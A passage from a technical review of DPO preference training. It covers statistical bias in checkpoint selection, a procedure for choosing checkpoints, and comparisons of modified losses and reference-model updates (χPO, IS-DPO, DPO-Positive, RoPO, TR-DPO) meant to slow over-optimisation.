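Whether such a drop matters depends on what training follows. After the later reinforcement-learning stage, the model's IFEval score was 88.2, far above where it had started. When another stage follows DPO, the best DPO checkpoint is the one that leads to the best final model, which may not be the one with the best scores at that point. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the team therefore took two DPO candidates into reinforcement learning. One had the highest average score, and the other scored slightly lower but gave better answers in the informal tests.

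DPO settings rank more consistently across tests of chat quality than across tests of separate skills. Mahadik and colleagues ranked settings on four chat benchmarks and on seven fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The average rank correlation between pairs of chat benchmarks ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, depending on model size, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 between pairs of fixed tests. One chat benchmark can therefore partly substitute for another, but a science test can't replace a test of instruction following.

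The choice of judge also had little effect on how settings ranked, except for very small models. Mahadik and colleagues had two different models judge the same answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for models of 1.7B and larger, but the correlation was −0.27 at 0.6B. Even judges that agree closely could share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

### How chance flatters the best checkpoint

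A win rate measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true win rate. With 805 prompts and a true win rate of 50%, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{805}}=0.0176$$

or about 1.8 percentage points.

Picking the highest of several scores biases the result upward. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, and their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.76 points. The highest of ten such scores is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint would appear to have a win rate of about 52.7%, which is $1.54\times1.76=2.7$ points too high.

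In practice the errors are not independent, because every checkpoint answers the same prompts. Some prompts come with a weak comparison response, and nearly every checkpoint wins on those. If the test happens to contain many of them, all ten scores rise together, which does not affect which one is highest. Only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints can create a false winner. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two checkpoints' errors and $s$ is the standard error of one score, the best of ten looks too good by

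$$1.54\,s\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

At a true win rate of 50%, $\rho$ is 0 if two checkpoints get the same verdict on 50% of the prompts, 0.6 at 80%, and 0.8 at 90%. The next table gives the results for 805 prompts.

| Prompts with the same verdict | How much too good the best of ten looks | Standard error of the difference between two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 80% | 1.7 points | 1.6 points |
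| 90% | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |

A developer should compare two checkpoints prompt by prompt, rather than comparing their overall win rates as if they came from separate sets of prompts. Even then, small differences are hard to detect. If the checkpoints get the same result on 80% of prompts, it takes about 2,000 prompts for a 2-point difference to equal twice its standard error. With 805 prompts, two equally good checkpoints will show a drop of 1.6 points or more about one time in six, so a rule that stops training at the first decline would often stop it because of noise.

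Shared prompts don't remove the randomness in writing and judging the answers. When Ettinger and colleagues evaluated the same model repeatedly on AlpacaEval, its score had a standard deviation of 1.24 points. Shared prompts also don't remove errors common to all the scores. If the prompts were unusually easy, all ten win rates are too high, including the one the developer reports.

The bias is greatest when the checkpoints are equally good. If one is really eight points better than the rest, it will almost always score highest, and chance will add little to its lead. Barla and colleagues chose the best epoch using the same 805 prompts they used for the reported win rates, so those win rates are probably slightly too high for every method. This would distort the comparison between methods only if it raised some methods' win rates more than others'.

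### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

These findings suggest the following procedure.

1. Save checkpoints densely in the first epoch, for example every 5% of the epoch up to 30% and every 10% after that, then once or twice in each later epoch. The four checkpoints in the Reddit runs were too far apart to locate a peak near the start. Thirteen copies of an 8B model take up about 210 GB at two bytes per weight, while adapters need only a small fraction of that. The SFT model should also be a candidate, because a badly tuned DPO run can end up below it.

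2. Generate answers to held-out prompts with each checkpoint. The prompts should resemble what users will ask and appear in neither the SFT data nor the preference pairs. Before looking at any scores, set aside a second group of prompts for the last step. Use the same generation settings for every checkpoint, and record the length of the answers, the share that reach the length limit, and the KL divergence.

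3. Judge the answers against fixed comparison responses, with a correction for length. The SFT model's own answers are convenient for this, since its win rate against itself is 50% by definition. The judge should see each pair in both orders, or at least in random order. Reading a few dozen answers from the leading checkpoints can reveal repetition or odd phrasing that a judge overlooks, and a second judge can show whether the ranking depends on the first.

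4. Run capability and refusal tests on the leading checkpoints. The capability tests should include skills that the preference data do not target, because that is where a chat score is least likely to reveal damage. The refusal tests need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, since a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful ones. These tests matter even when the training is meant to make refusals more common, since it had the opposite effect in the experiment by Razin and colleagues.

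5. Choose a checkpoint. It is best to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable on each test, then discard any checkpoint that exceeds it. Among the others, a high score is more credible if the neighbouring checkpoints are also high, whereas an isolated spike is probably chance. If several checkpoints are too close to separate, the earliest is a sensible choice, because it has usually moved the least from the reference model.

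6. Confirm the choice on the prompts set aside in step 2. Compare the chosen checkpoint with the SFT model and with the end of the run, and report this score instead of the one that led to the choice. If the developer goes back and tries other checkpoints because the result is disappointing, these prompts become part of the selection too, and a fair test needs another new set. A model retrained on a shorter schedule also needs its own confirmation, because it is a different model from the checkpoint that inspired it.

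## Which changes to the loss slow the decline?

In a two-epoch test, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) and importance-sampled DPO (IS-DPO) avoided the late decline seen in ordinary DPO. Adding an SFT term or a length penalty did not prevent it. The test used a single 3B model, and χPO did poorly in other experiments where the preference pairs came from other models.

IPO, label smoothing and adaptive β change how far the loss pushes apart the two responses in a pair. Most of the losses discussed here also account for how probable the chosen response is after training, which the DPO loss does not.

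### A two-epoch comparison

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary DPO with four alternatives: DPO with an SFT term, DPO with a length penalty, χPO, and the paper's own method, IS-DPO. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries for two epochs at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. An 8B "gold" reward model both labelled the pairs and judged the trained models' summaries, so the labels and the final scores follow the same standard.

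At β = 0.01, ordinary DPO and the versions with an SFT term or a length penalty reached their best win rates after training on 30–40% of the data. Their win rates then fell while the KL divergence kept rising. χPO did not over-optimise in this way, and IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off at a much lower KL divergence. The curves average three training runs per method.

### Adding an SFT term

The simplest change is to keep training on the chosen responses with the SFT loss during DPO:

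$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+SFT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\eta\beta}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

The positive number $\eta$ sets the strength of the added SFT term. Suppose $\eta$ and β are both 0.1. A model that gives the chosen and rejected responses log-probabilities of −115 and −128 has the same DPO loss as one that gives them −130 and −143. The SFT term makes the second model's loss 0.15 higher than the first's, so training now favours the first.

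Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this loss from a worst-case argument. Imagine an opponent who chooses the reward function after seeing the model. The function must fit the recorded preferences reasonably well, but is otherwise as unfavourable to the model as possible. The opponent can give a low reward to a response that appears in no pair without contradicting any recorded preference, so a model that favours such responses does badly. The objective is

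$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\;\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(r)+\eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{chosen}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big\}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(r)$ measures how badly the reward function fits the preferences. Under certain conditions, the maximum and minimum can swap places. For a fixed reward function, the best model is then the reweighted reference from the derivation of DPO, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\log Z(x)$. The reward of a chosen response is β times its log-ratio, plus the same $\beta\log Z(x)$. Subtracting one from the other leaves minus β times the log-ratio, which is the SFT term up to a constant.

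Liu and colleagues point out that β only scales the gradient for each pair, while the SFT term also changes its direction. At margin $m$, the gradient raises the chosen response's log-probability with weight $\sigma(-m)+\eta$ and lowers the rejected response's with weight $\sigma(-m)$, both in units of β, where $\eta$ comes from the SFT term. With $\eta=0.1$, these weights are 0.28 and 0.18 at a margin of 1.5. At a margin of 4.34, they are 0.113 and 0.013, so training is mostly SFT on the chosen responses. Over several epochs, the model could memorise those responses instead of overfitting the preferences. There is also still no limit on how far the rejected response's log-probability can fall.

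In their own experiments, Liu and colleagues applied the loss to two versions of the Zephyr recipe. The chosen responses lost less probability than under DPO, and scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 improved. But the early peak in the two-epoch test shows that these benefits don't guarantee protection in a longer run. The loss adds negligible computation because DPO already computes the log-probability of every chosen response. However, developers have to tune $\eta$ as well as β.

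### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, proposed a loss aimed directly at likelihood displacement. DPO-Positive reduces the margin whenever the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model. Writing $h_w$ and $h_l$ for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_w-h_l-\lambda\max(0,-h_w)\big]\Big)$$

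where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the log-ratios are +5 and −10, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as in DPO. If they are −10 and −25, the DPO margin at β = 0.1 is again 1.5, but with $\lambda=5$ the DPO-Positive margin is −3.5 and the loss is 3.53 instead of 0.20. The push to raise the chosen response is also six times as strong relative to the push on the rejected one. Once the chosen response is back at its reference probability, the penalty disappears, whereas the SFT term keeps pushing.

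The chosen response can still become less probable under the penalty, because the model can offset the penalty by lowering the rejected response's log-ratio. With the chosen response's log-ratio still at −10, the model could bring the margin back to zero by lowering the rejected response's log-ratio to −60. The penalty may also block useful changes, since win rates in the Reddit runs rose at first as chosen responses became less probable. A large $\lambda$ would discourage this early drop in probability as well as the later, harmful one.

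Nguyen and colleagues did not include DPO-Positive in their comparison, so their results don't show whether it would prevent a late decline. It should help most where displacement is clearly harmful, as in the refusal experiments by Razin and colleagues. A developer could test whether it helps by tracking the quality of the model's answers as well as the probability of the chosen responses, since the penalty will almost certainly raise that probability whether or not the answers improve.

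### Penalising length

Park and colleagues targeted the growth in response length. They subtracted $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the original objective, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, then repeated the derivation of DPO. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta h_w-\beta h_l+\alpha\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)\Big)$$

The plus sign penalizes length because it shrinks the gradient on pairs with a longer chosen response. With $\alpha=0.01$, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts training with a margin of 1, so the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the factor is 0.73. For a true preference rate of 80% and $\beta=0.1$, the log-ratio gap that minimizes the loss falls from 13.9 to 3.9 when the chosen response is longer and rises to 23.9 when it is shorter. With only one verdict per pair, however, the loss-minimizing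 gap is still infinite.

Park and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and β on HH and the Reddit summaries. At the same β, the length penalty shortened responses but did not significantly change the win rate. Models with a low β and the penalty wrote responses about as long as those of ordinary DPO models at β = 0.5, but had win rates close to 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on the Reddit data. They had also moved further from the reference model. The penalty therefore lets a developer use a lower β without making responses much longer.

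The long-run evidence is mixed. The penalised model kept improving for two epochs on HH, but Rafailov and colleagues found in their Reddit runs that the penalty shifted the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate without eliminating over-optimisation. Their penalised 2.8B model had better length-corrected win rates, but did worse than ordinary DPO when the KL constraint was weak. The two-epoch test, also on Reddit summaries, is consistent with their findings.

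One reason may be that a length penalty corrects only one known bias. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may not stop a model from exploiting other features of the data. The loss also uses the lengths of the dataset's responses, not those of the responses the model writes. Park and colleagues found that a DPO model's implicit reward had little relation to length on the dataset's responses, but length explained 30–46% of the reward's variation on the model's own responses. Some of that relation arises because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens, but the result still shows how differently the two sets of responses can behave.

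### Why a KL penalty tolerates rare responses

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that DPO over-optimises partly because its KL penalty is too weak, not only because the data contain too little information. The problem is clearest for a response that the reference model rarely generates and whose reward looks higher in the data than it is.

Suppose the reference model writes such a response once in a thousand times. Its true reward is low, but a mistaken label makes its estimated reward 0.7 higher than that of every other response. At β = 0.1, the model that maximizes estimated reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the odds of this response by $e^{7}$, or about 1,100, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 52%. The KL divergence is only 2.9 because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the log-ratio for this response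 is only 6.3 even though it has become 523 times as probable.

The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\Big)^2\right]$$

For the model that gives the rare response a probability of 52%, this divergence is about 136. Multiplied by β, it gives a penalty of 13.6 units of reward, far more than the estimated gain of less than 0.4. Adding the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty reduces the best probability for the rare response from 52% to about 0.6%, so the estimation error affects few of the model's responses.

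Huang and colleagues keep both penalties because the chi-squared penalty alone lacks some properties that the DPO derivation needs. Write $z$ for the probability of a response under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Solving the new objective for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi(z)+\text{a term that depends only on }x,\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

DPO has $\log z$ in place of $\phi(z)$, so the change takes one line of code. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, write the χPO loss for one pair as

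$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(z_w)-\beta\phi(z_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the ratios for the chosen and rejected responses, and the clipping keeps the margin between $-2R$ and $2R$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. If β = 0.1 and the rejected response stays at its reference probability, DPO reaches a margin of 1.5 when the chosen response is 3.3 million times as probable as before, while χPO reaches it at only 13 times.

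χPO discourages large increases in the probability of responses in the data, but its loss hardly opposes further displacement once both responses have become improbable. When $z$ is close to zero, $\phi(z)$ is almost equal to $\log z$, so the loss is almost the same as in DPO.

The penalty can also hold back real improvements. If the rare response in the example were truly better than the others, χPO would still limit its probability to about 0.6%. A lower β would allow a higher probability, but it would also relax the penalty on responses with overestimated rewards.

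### What must the data cover?

The main theoretical advantage of χPO concerns coverage, which describes how well the responses in the data represent those that a given model would write. If the reference model wrote the pairs, Huang and colleagues measure it as

$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

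A lower value means better coverage. The reference model has a coefficient of 1. A model that splits its probability evenly between two responses, each with a reference probability of 25%, has a coefficient of 2. A model that always writes the same response, which has a reference probability of 0.1%, has a coefficient of 1,000. The coefficient rises with the chi-squared divergence, so penalizing that divergence also penalizes poor coverage.

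The usual guarantees for methods such as DPO require the data to cover every model that training might choose. Otherwise, training could make the model favor a response that is overestimated and barely covered by the data. χPO has a stronger guarantee. Given enough pairs, it should do nearly as well as any good model that the data cover well, even if they cover other models poorly. It should also never do much worse than the reference model, which the data always cover well.

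According to Barla and colleagues, the bound on χPO's shortfall is proportional to $\sqrt{C/N}$, where $C$ is the coefficient of the comparison model and $N$ is the number of pairs. The same bound therefore requires 100 times as many pairs when $C$ is 200 as when it is 2. This assumes that the developer knows $C$ when setting β. Otherwise, the bound is proportional to $C/\sqrt N$, and the number of pairs needed grows with the square of $C$.

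Liu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for DPO with an SFT term, but Huang and colleagues object that it requires a convex set of models, meaning that averaging the probabilities of any two models in the set gives another model in the set. Neural networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex set, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without one. The theory therefore doesn't carry over to real language models, although the SFT term could still be useful.

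Even χPO's guarantee applies only to the model that minimises the loss on a given dataset. It doesn't cover earlier checkpoints or the effect of a second epoch, so it doesn't directly show how long to train.

### Reweighting old pairs

IS-DPO starts from a different problem, which is that the pairs become less representative of the model's own responses as training goes on. For small log-ratio gaps $H$, the DPO loss is approximately

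$$0.693-\tfrac12\beta H+\tfrac18\beta^2H^2$$

The middle term widens the gap, and the squared term limits it. If the current model had generated both responses, the average gradient of the squared term would be proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the term would act as a KL penalty. With old pairs, this is roughly true only while the model is close to the reference.

The reason lies in the gradient. For two independent responses from the same source, and with $h$ for the log-ratio of a response, the average gradient of $\tfrac12H^2$ is

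$$2\,\mathbb{E}\big[h\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}[h]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]$$

When the responses come from the current model, the second term is zero because probabilities add up to 1, and the first is twice the gradient of the KL divergence. When they come from the reference model, the second term remains. Nguyen and colleagues interpret it as a push that lowers the probability of both responses. Taken together, however, the two terms restrain differences between log-ratios. They don't prevent both probabilities from falling, but this is a weaker problem than causing the fall.

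Importance sampling corrects for the mismatch by giving more weight to pairs that the current model would be likely to write. The loss for a pair is

$$-w\,\log\sigma\big(\beta h_w-\beta h_l\big),\qquad w=\min\!\big(e^{h_w+h_l},\,\epsilon\big)$$

Without the cap $\epsilon$, the weight is the probability that the current model writes both responses, divided by the probability that the reference model does. With this weight, the average over old pairs equals, in expectation, the average over new pairs from the current model. This requires that the two models can write the same responses.

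The weights vary widely because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Log-ratios of +5 and −10 give a weight of 0.007, while +5 and +3 give about 3,000 before the cap. A few pairs like the second would dominate training, so $\epsilon$ limits their influence but adds some bias. In the tests on summaries, a cap of about 2.7 gave the highest win rate, around 92%. The program should also treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss just by making both responses less probable.

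The weights slow the decline in a long run because both responses in a pair tend to lose probability, which shrinks the pair's weight and its updates. At β = 0.01, the KL divergence levelled off at about 30 without a stopping point chosen on held-out data. But the weights cannot reverse a decline that has already happened. A pair with log-ratios of −10 and −25 has a weight of about $6\times10^{-16}$, which is too small for training on that pair to restore the chosen response's probability.

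IS-DPO needs almost no extra computation because DPO already computes all the probabilities used in the weight. At β = 0.1, it had the best win rate even though it moved further from the reference model than the other methods, so its advantage doesn't come simply from staying closer to that model. Its performance is less certain with much longer responses, whose weights are more extreme, and with models larger than 3B parameters, which Nguyen and colleagues did not test.

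They also trained models for one epoch at β = 0.05 on HH and UltraFeedback. The first two score columns are win rates on HH against the chosen responses, judged by a reward model and by GPT-4. The last two are for models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Loss | HH, reward model | HH, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
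| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat ordinary DPO on HH by about three points with both judges, the reward model and GPT-4. The AlpacaEval differences between IS-DPO, χPO and DPO are too small to separate the methods reliably, because a win rate of 6% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The length penalty improved results with the reward model as judge but lowered them by 13 points with GPT-4. GPT-4's bias toward long answers could explain part of that difference.

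### When other models wrote the pairs

The guarantee for χPO and the weights in IS-DPO are both valid only if the reference model wrote the responses. Rashidinejad and Tian tested several losses with and without this condition. In two settings, they trained Llama 3 8B on existing preference pairs from HelpSteer2 (about 7,000) or UltraFeedback (about 61,000). In the other two, they started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, had it write new responses to the same prompts, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

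| Loss | HelpSteer2, existing pairs | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, existing pairs | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 11.0% | 33.7% | 18.7% | 44.1% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
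| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

χPO did much worse than DPO on existing pairs but about as well or slightly better on the model's own responses. This is what one would expect if the source of the pairs matters, although the starting model also differed between the two kinds of setting. Neither the SFT term nor the length penalty beat ordinary DPO on existing pairs.

Rashidinejad and Tian also prove that these losses can fail when the data come from elsewhere. In one example with three responses, a poor response appears in a single comparison and happens to win. With a probability of at least 10%, DPO, IPO and χPO (for β up to 1/3) then lose more than 0.15 units of reward on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the rest of the dataset is large. In another example, the starting model is already optimal, but its most likely response is rare in the data and loses by chance. DPO, DPO with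 an SFT term, and χPO (for β up to 1) can then make the model worse. The examples are artificial, but real datasets also contain many responses that appear in only one comparison.

Barla and colleagues got a different ranking on UltraFeedback. At its best epoch, Llama 3 8B won 70.7% of comparisons with the initial model when trained with χPO, and 69.7% when trained with DPO plus an SFT term. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 82.8% and 72.4%. The two studies used different judges and training setups, so it remains unclear how these losses rank. Figures from the best epochs also don't show which loss did more to slow the later decline.

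POWER-DL, the method that Rashidinejad and Tian propose, had the highest scores in their table. It removes the reference model from the loss, divides log-probabilities by response length, and adds an SFT term:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+1}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+1}{|y_l|}\right]\right)-\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

DL stands for dynamic labels. During training, the label of each pair moves gradually towards the value at which the preference part of the gradient would be zero. The model learns the preference in frequent comparisons before their labels have moved far, but for rare comparisons the label moves first and the model stays close to where it started. The proof assumes that the same comparisons occur many times, whereas most language-model datasets contain each pair once, so the labels may be less effective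 at separating reliable preferences from unreliable ones in practice.

POWER-DL could suit long runs well because its gradients fade, but the benchmark scores come from finished models and don't test this. A useful experiment would train POWER-DL, IS-DPO and χPO for several epochs on existing pairs and on the model's own responses, and score every checkpoint with the same judge.

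## Do weight limits, new reference models, ensembles or fresh data help?

Some remedies leave the DPO loss almost unchanged and instead change which weights training can adjust, which model serves as the reference, how many models generate the answer, or where the preference pairs come from. Low-rank adapters alone do not prevent a decline late in training. The most direct evidence is for PEPO, an ensemble method whose win rate levelled off over several epochs while ordinary DPO's fell. However, PEPO makes generation slower. Training on fresh pairs let a model improve for three rounds when the labels were clean, but not when some were wrong.

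### Limits on the weights

A low-rank adapter freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses $W_0+BA$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072. The low rank restricts the directions in which the matrix can change, but not the size of the change, since the entries of $B$ and $A$ can grow without limit. It doesn't limit the KL divergence either. The DPO models that declined in the experiments by Barla and colleagues had rank-16 adapters on every linear layer, so adapters alone are not enough to prevent a decline.

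Yang and colleagues propose a tighter restriction called RoPO (weight-Rotated Preference Optimization). Each output of a layer depends on one vector of weights, which they call a neuron. They suspect that part of the model's knowledge lies in the angles between these vectors, and they measure how spread out the vectors are by their hyperspherical energy:

$$\mathrm{HE}=\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{\lVert \hat w_i-\hat w_j\rVert}$$

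Here $\hat w_i$ is the $i$-th vector rescaled to length 1. The energy rises as the vectors get closer together. Two vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart, so each of their two terms in the sum is 0.71. At 60 degrees they are 1 apart, and each term is 1.

RoPO applies the same rotation to all the vectors in a matrix and then rescales each one, which leaves the energy unchanged. It builds the rotation from many small ones, each turning two coordinates by a trainable angle. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this takes about 12,300 trainable numbers, less than a tenth as many as a rank-16 adapter.

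The table compares ordinary DPO, DPO with rank-16 adapters, and RoPO after one epoch on UltraFeedback. The scores are percentage win rates against GPT-4, weighted for length, with average response length in brackets. The last two columns estimate how much the plain win rate differs from ordinary DPO's, using the average lengths to undo the weighting.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | Adapters | RoPO | Plain win rate, adapters | Plain win rate, RoPO |
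|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 10.19 (1347) | 10.01 (983) | 13.03 (1038) | −28% | −1% |
| Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | 14.71 (1614) | 11.63 (1450) | 15.85 (1419) | −29% | −5% |
| Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | 14.78 (1591) | 17.71 (996) | 22.84 (968) | −25% | −6% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 10.75 (1144) | 10.04 (1000) | 11.38 (1062) | −18% | −2% |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 15.35 (1567) | 16.50 (1515) | 18.63 (1509) | +4% | +17% |
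| Llama 3 8B, MT-Bench | 20.86 (1060) | 13.40 (992) | 26.20 (1010) | −40% | +20% |

RoPO has the best weighted score in every row, but the weighting heavily favours short answers. A model that wins as often with answers half as long gets twice the score. For Mistral, RoPO won slightly less often than DPO with responses 12% to 39% shorter, which may well be a good trade-off. For Llama, the lengths were similar and RoPO was clearly ahead on two of the three benchmarks. Ordinary adapters also shortened the responses, but they lowered the unweighted win rate much more.

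Yang and colleagues also measured diversity by counting distinct sequences of one to four words, and RoPO scored about 6 points higher than DPO on average. Longer texts tend to repeat more phrases, so the difference in length could explain part of this gap. On eight tests of commonsense reasoning, Llama's average accuracy was 83.8% after DPO, 85.0% with ordinary adapters and 85.4% with RoPO, so the adapters preserved nearly as much of this skill as RoPO did.

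### Does crowding among neurons cause the decline?

The evidence that hyperspherical energy plays a causal role in the harm is that DPO raised it in the middle and upper layers, and that it changed more at lower values of β. But a lower β usually lets training change the model more in every respect, so the energy could change more without causing any harm.

An ablation partly supports the causal view. Yang and colleagues applied the rotation to the other side of the weight matrix, which takes the same number of trainable parameters but doesn't preserve the angles between neurons. The weighted scores fell by 2.5 points on average. However, Mistral's responses on AlpacaEval 2 in this version averaged 1,086 in length, close to 1,038 with RoPO and far below 1,347 with DPO. Ordinary adapters don't hold the energy constant either, and models trained with them gave even shorter responses. Constant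 energy therefore isn't necessary to keep responses from growing longer, and the crowding looks more like a by-product of large weight changes than the cause of that growth.

RoPO's published scores come from the end of a single epoch, so they don't show whether RoPO would delay a later decline. A more direct test would be to train all the weights with DPO, add a penalty on changes in energy, and track response quality across checkpoints.

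### Moving the reference model

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, propose TR-DPO, in which the reference model changes during training. (TR stands for trust region, an optimisation technique that limits each stage to a neighbourhood of the current solution.) A soft update mixes the weights of the two models after every step:

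$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\alpha\,\theta+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

A hard update copies the trained model into the reference every $\tau$ steps and leaves the reference alone in between.

Updating the reference model during training can reduce over-optimisation, even though it loosens the tie to the SFT model. The argument is that as a margin grows, both the gradient and the curvature of the loss shrink towards zero. If chosen responses have begun to lose probability by then, further training can do little to reverse the fall. A hard update makes the reference model identical to the current model, which returns every margin to zero. For a pair with a margin of 3, the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ rises from 0.047 to 0.5, so the pair's weight in the gradient increases about tenfold.

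A stronger push doesn't have to be a push in the right direction, though. The loss still depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the renewed push could make both responses lose probability faster. In theory, moving the reference also resembles lowering β. If training reached its optimum before each hard update, the model after $k$ stages would be

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

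where $\pi_0$ is the SFT model. This is the solution of ordinary DPO with β divided by $k$. Three complete stages at β = 0.05 would therefore permit as much drift as one at β = 0.017. If TR-DPO has an advantage, it must come from the route that training takes, because a lower β would permit the same endpoint.

Soft updates can weaken the tie to the original model even more. With $\alpha=0.6$, the newest model and the two before it make up about 94% of the reference, so margins stay near zero and pairs keep almost their full weight throughout the run. The learning rate and the number of steps then become the main limits on drift.

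The experiments suggest that the route matters. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the toy experiment by Rafailov and colleagues with 100 random seeds. Ordinary DPO again moved probability to paths outside the preference pair, while both kinds of reference model update made those paths less likely and the chosen path more likely.

They then trained Pythia 2.8B on HH at several values of β and had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At a low KL divergence, DPO and TR-DPO had similar grades. As the divergence grew, DPO's grades began to fall first, while TR-DPO's reached a higher peak further from the SFT model. At the same KL divergence (β = 0.03 for TR-DPO and 0.01 for DPO), both the chosen and the rejected responses in the dataset were more probable under TR-DPO, so less probability had moved to other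 text. Each result comes from a separate one-epoch run, so the results don't show when a run starts to decline.

Direct comparisons were less consistent. Each cell in the next table shows the percentage of 500 prompts on which GPT-4 preferred TR-DPO, followed by the percentage on which it preferred DPO. The rest were ties. All runs used $\alpha=0.6$ or $\tau=512$.

| Pythia model | HH, soft | HH, hard | Reddit, soft | Reddit, hard |
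|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 42.4 to 32.4 | 39.8 to 36.8 | 46.4 to 41.8 | 47.4 to 42.0 |
| 6.9B | 35.0 to 40.6 | 39.6 to 37.4 | 40.0 to 47.8 | 49.4 to 41.0 |
| 12B | 40.0 to 36.0 | 39.4 to 34.2 | 43.8 to 45.0 | 42.0 to 45.6 |

TR-DPO won eight of the twelve comparisons, but the standard error of each difference is about 4 points, so most of these wins could be due to chance. The Reddit results for hard updates are especially difficult to interpret. With 73,396 pairs and 128 per step, the epoch has about 573 steps, so the reference changed only once, about 60 steps before the end. By then the learning rate had fallen to about an eighth of its peak. Such a late change is unlikely to account for a lead of 8 points.

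It is also unclear how quickly the reference model should be updated. On HH, hard updates every 64 steps did much worse than ordinary DPO, losing 51.0% of comparisons and winning 29.6%. But a soft update with $\alpha=0.6$ beat ordinary DPO, even though it keeps the reference much closer to the trained model than those hard updates do. How far the reference lags behind the trained model therefore cannot explain both results.

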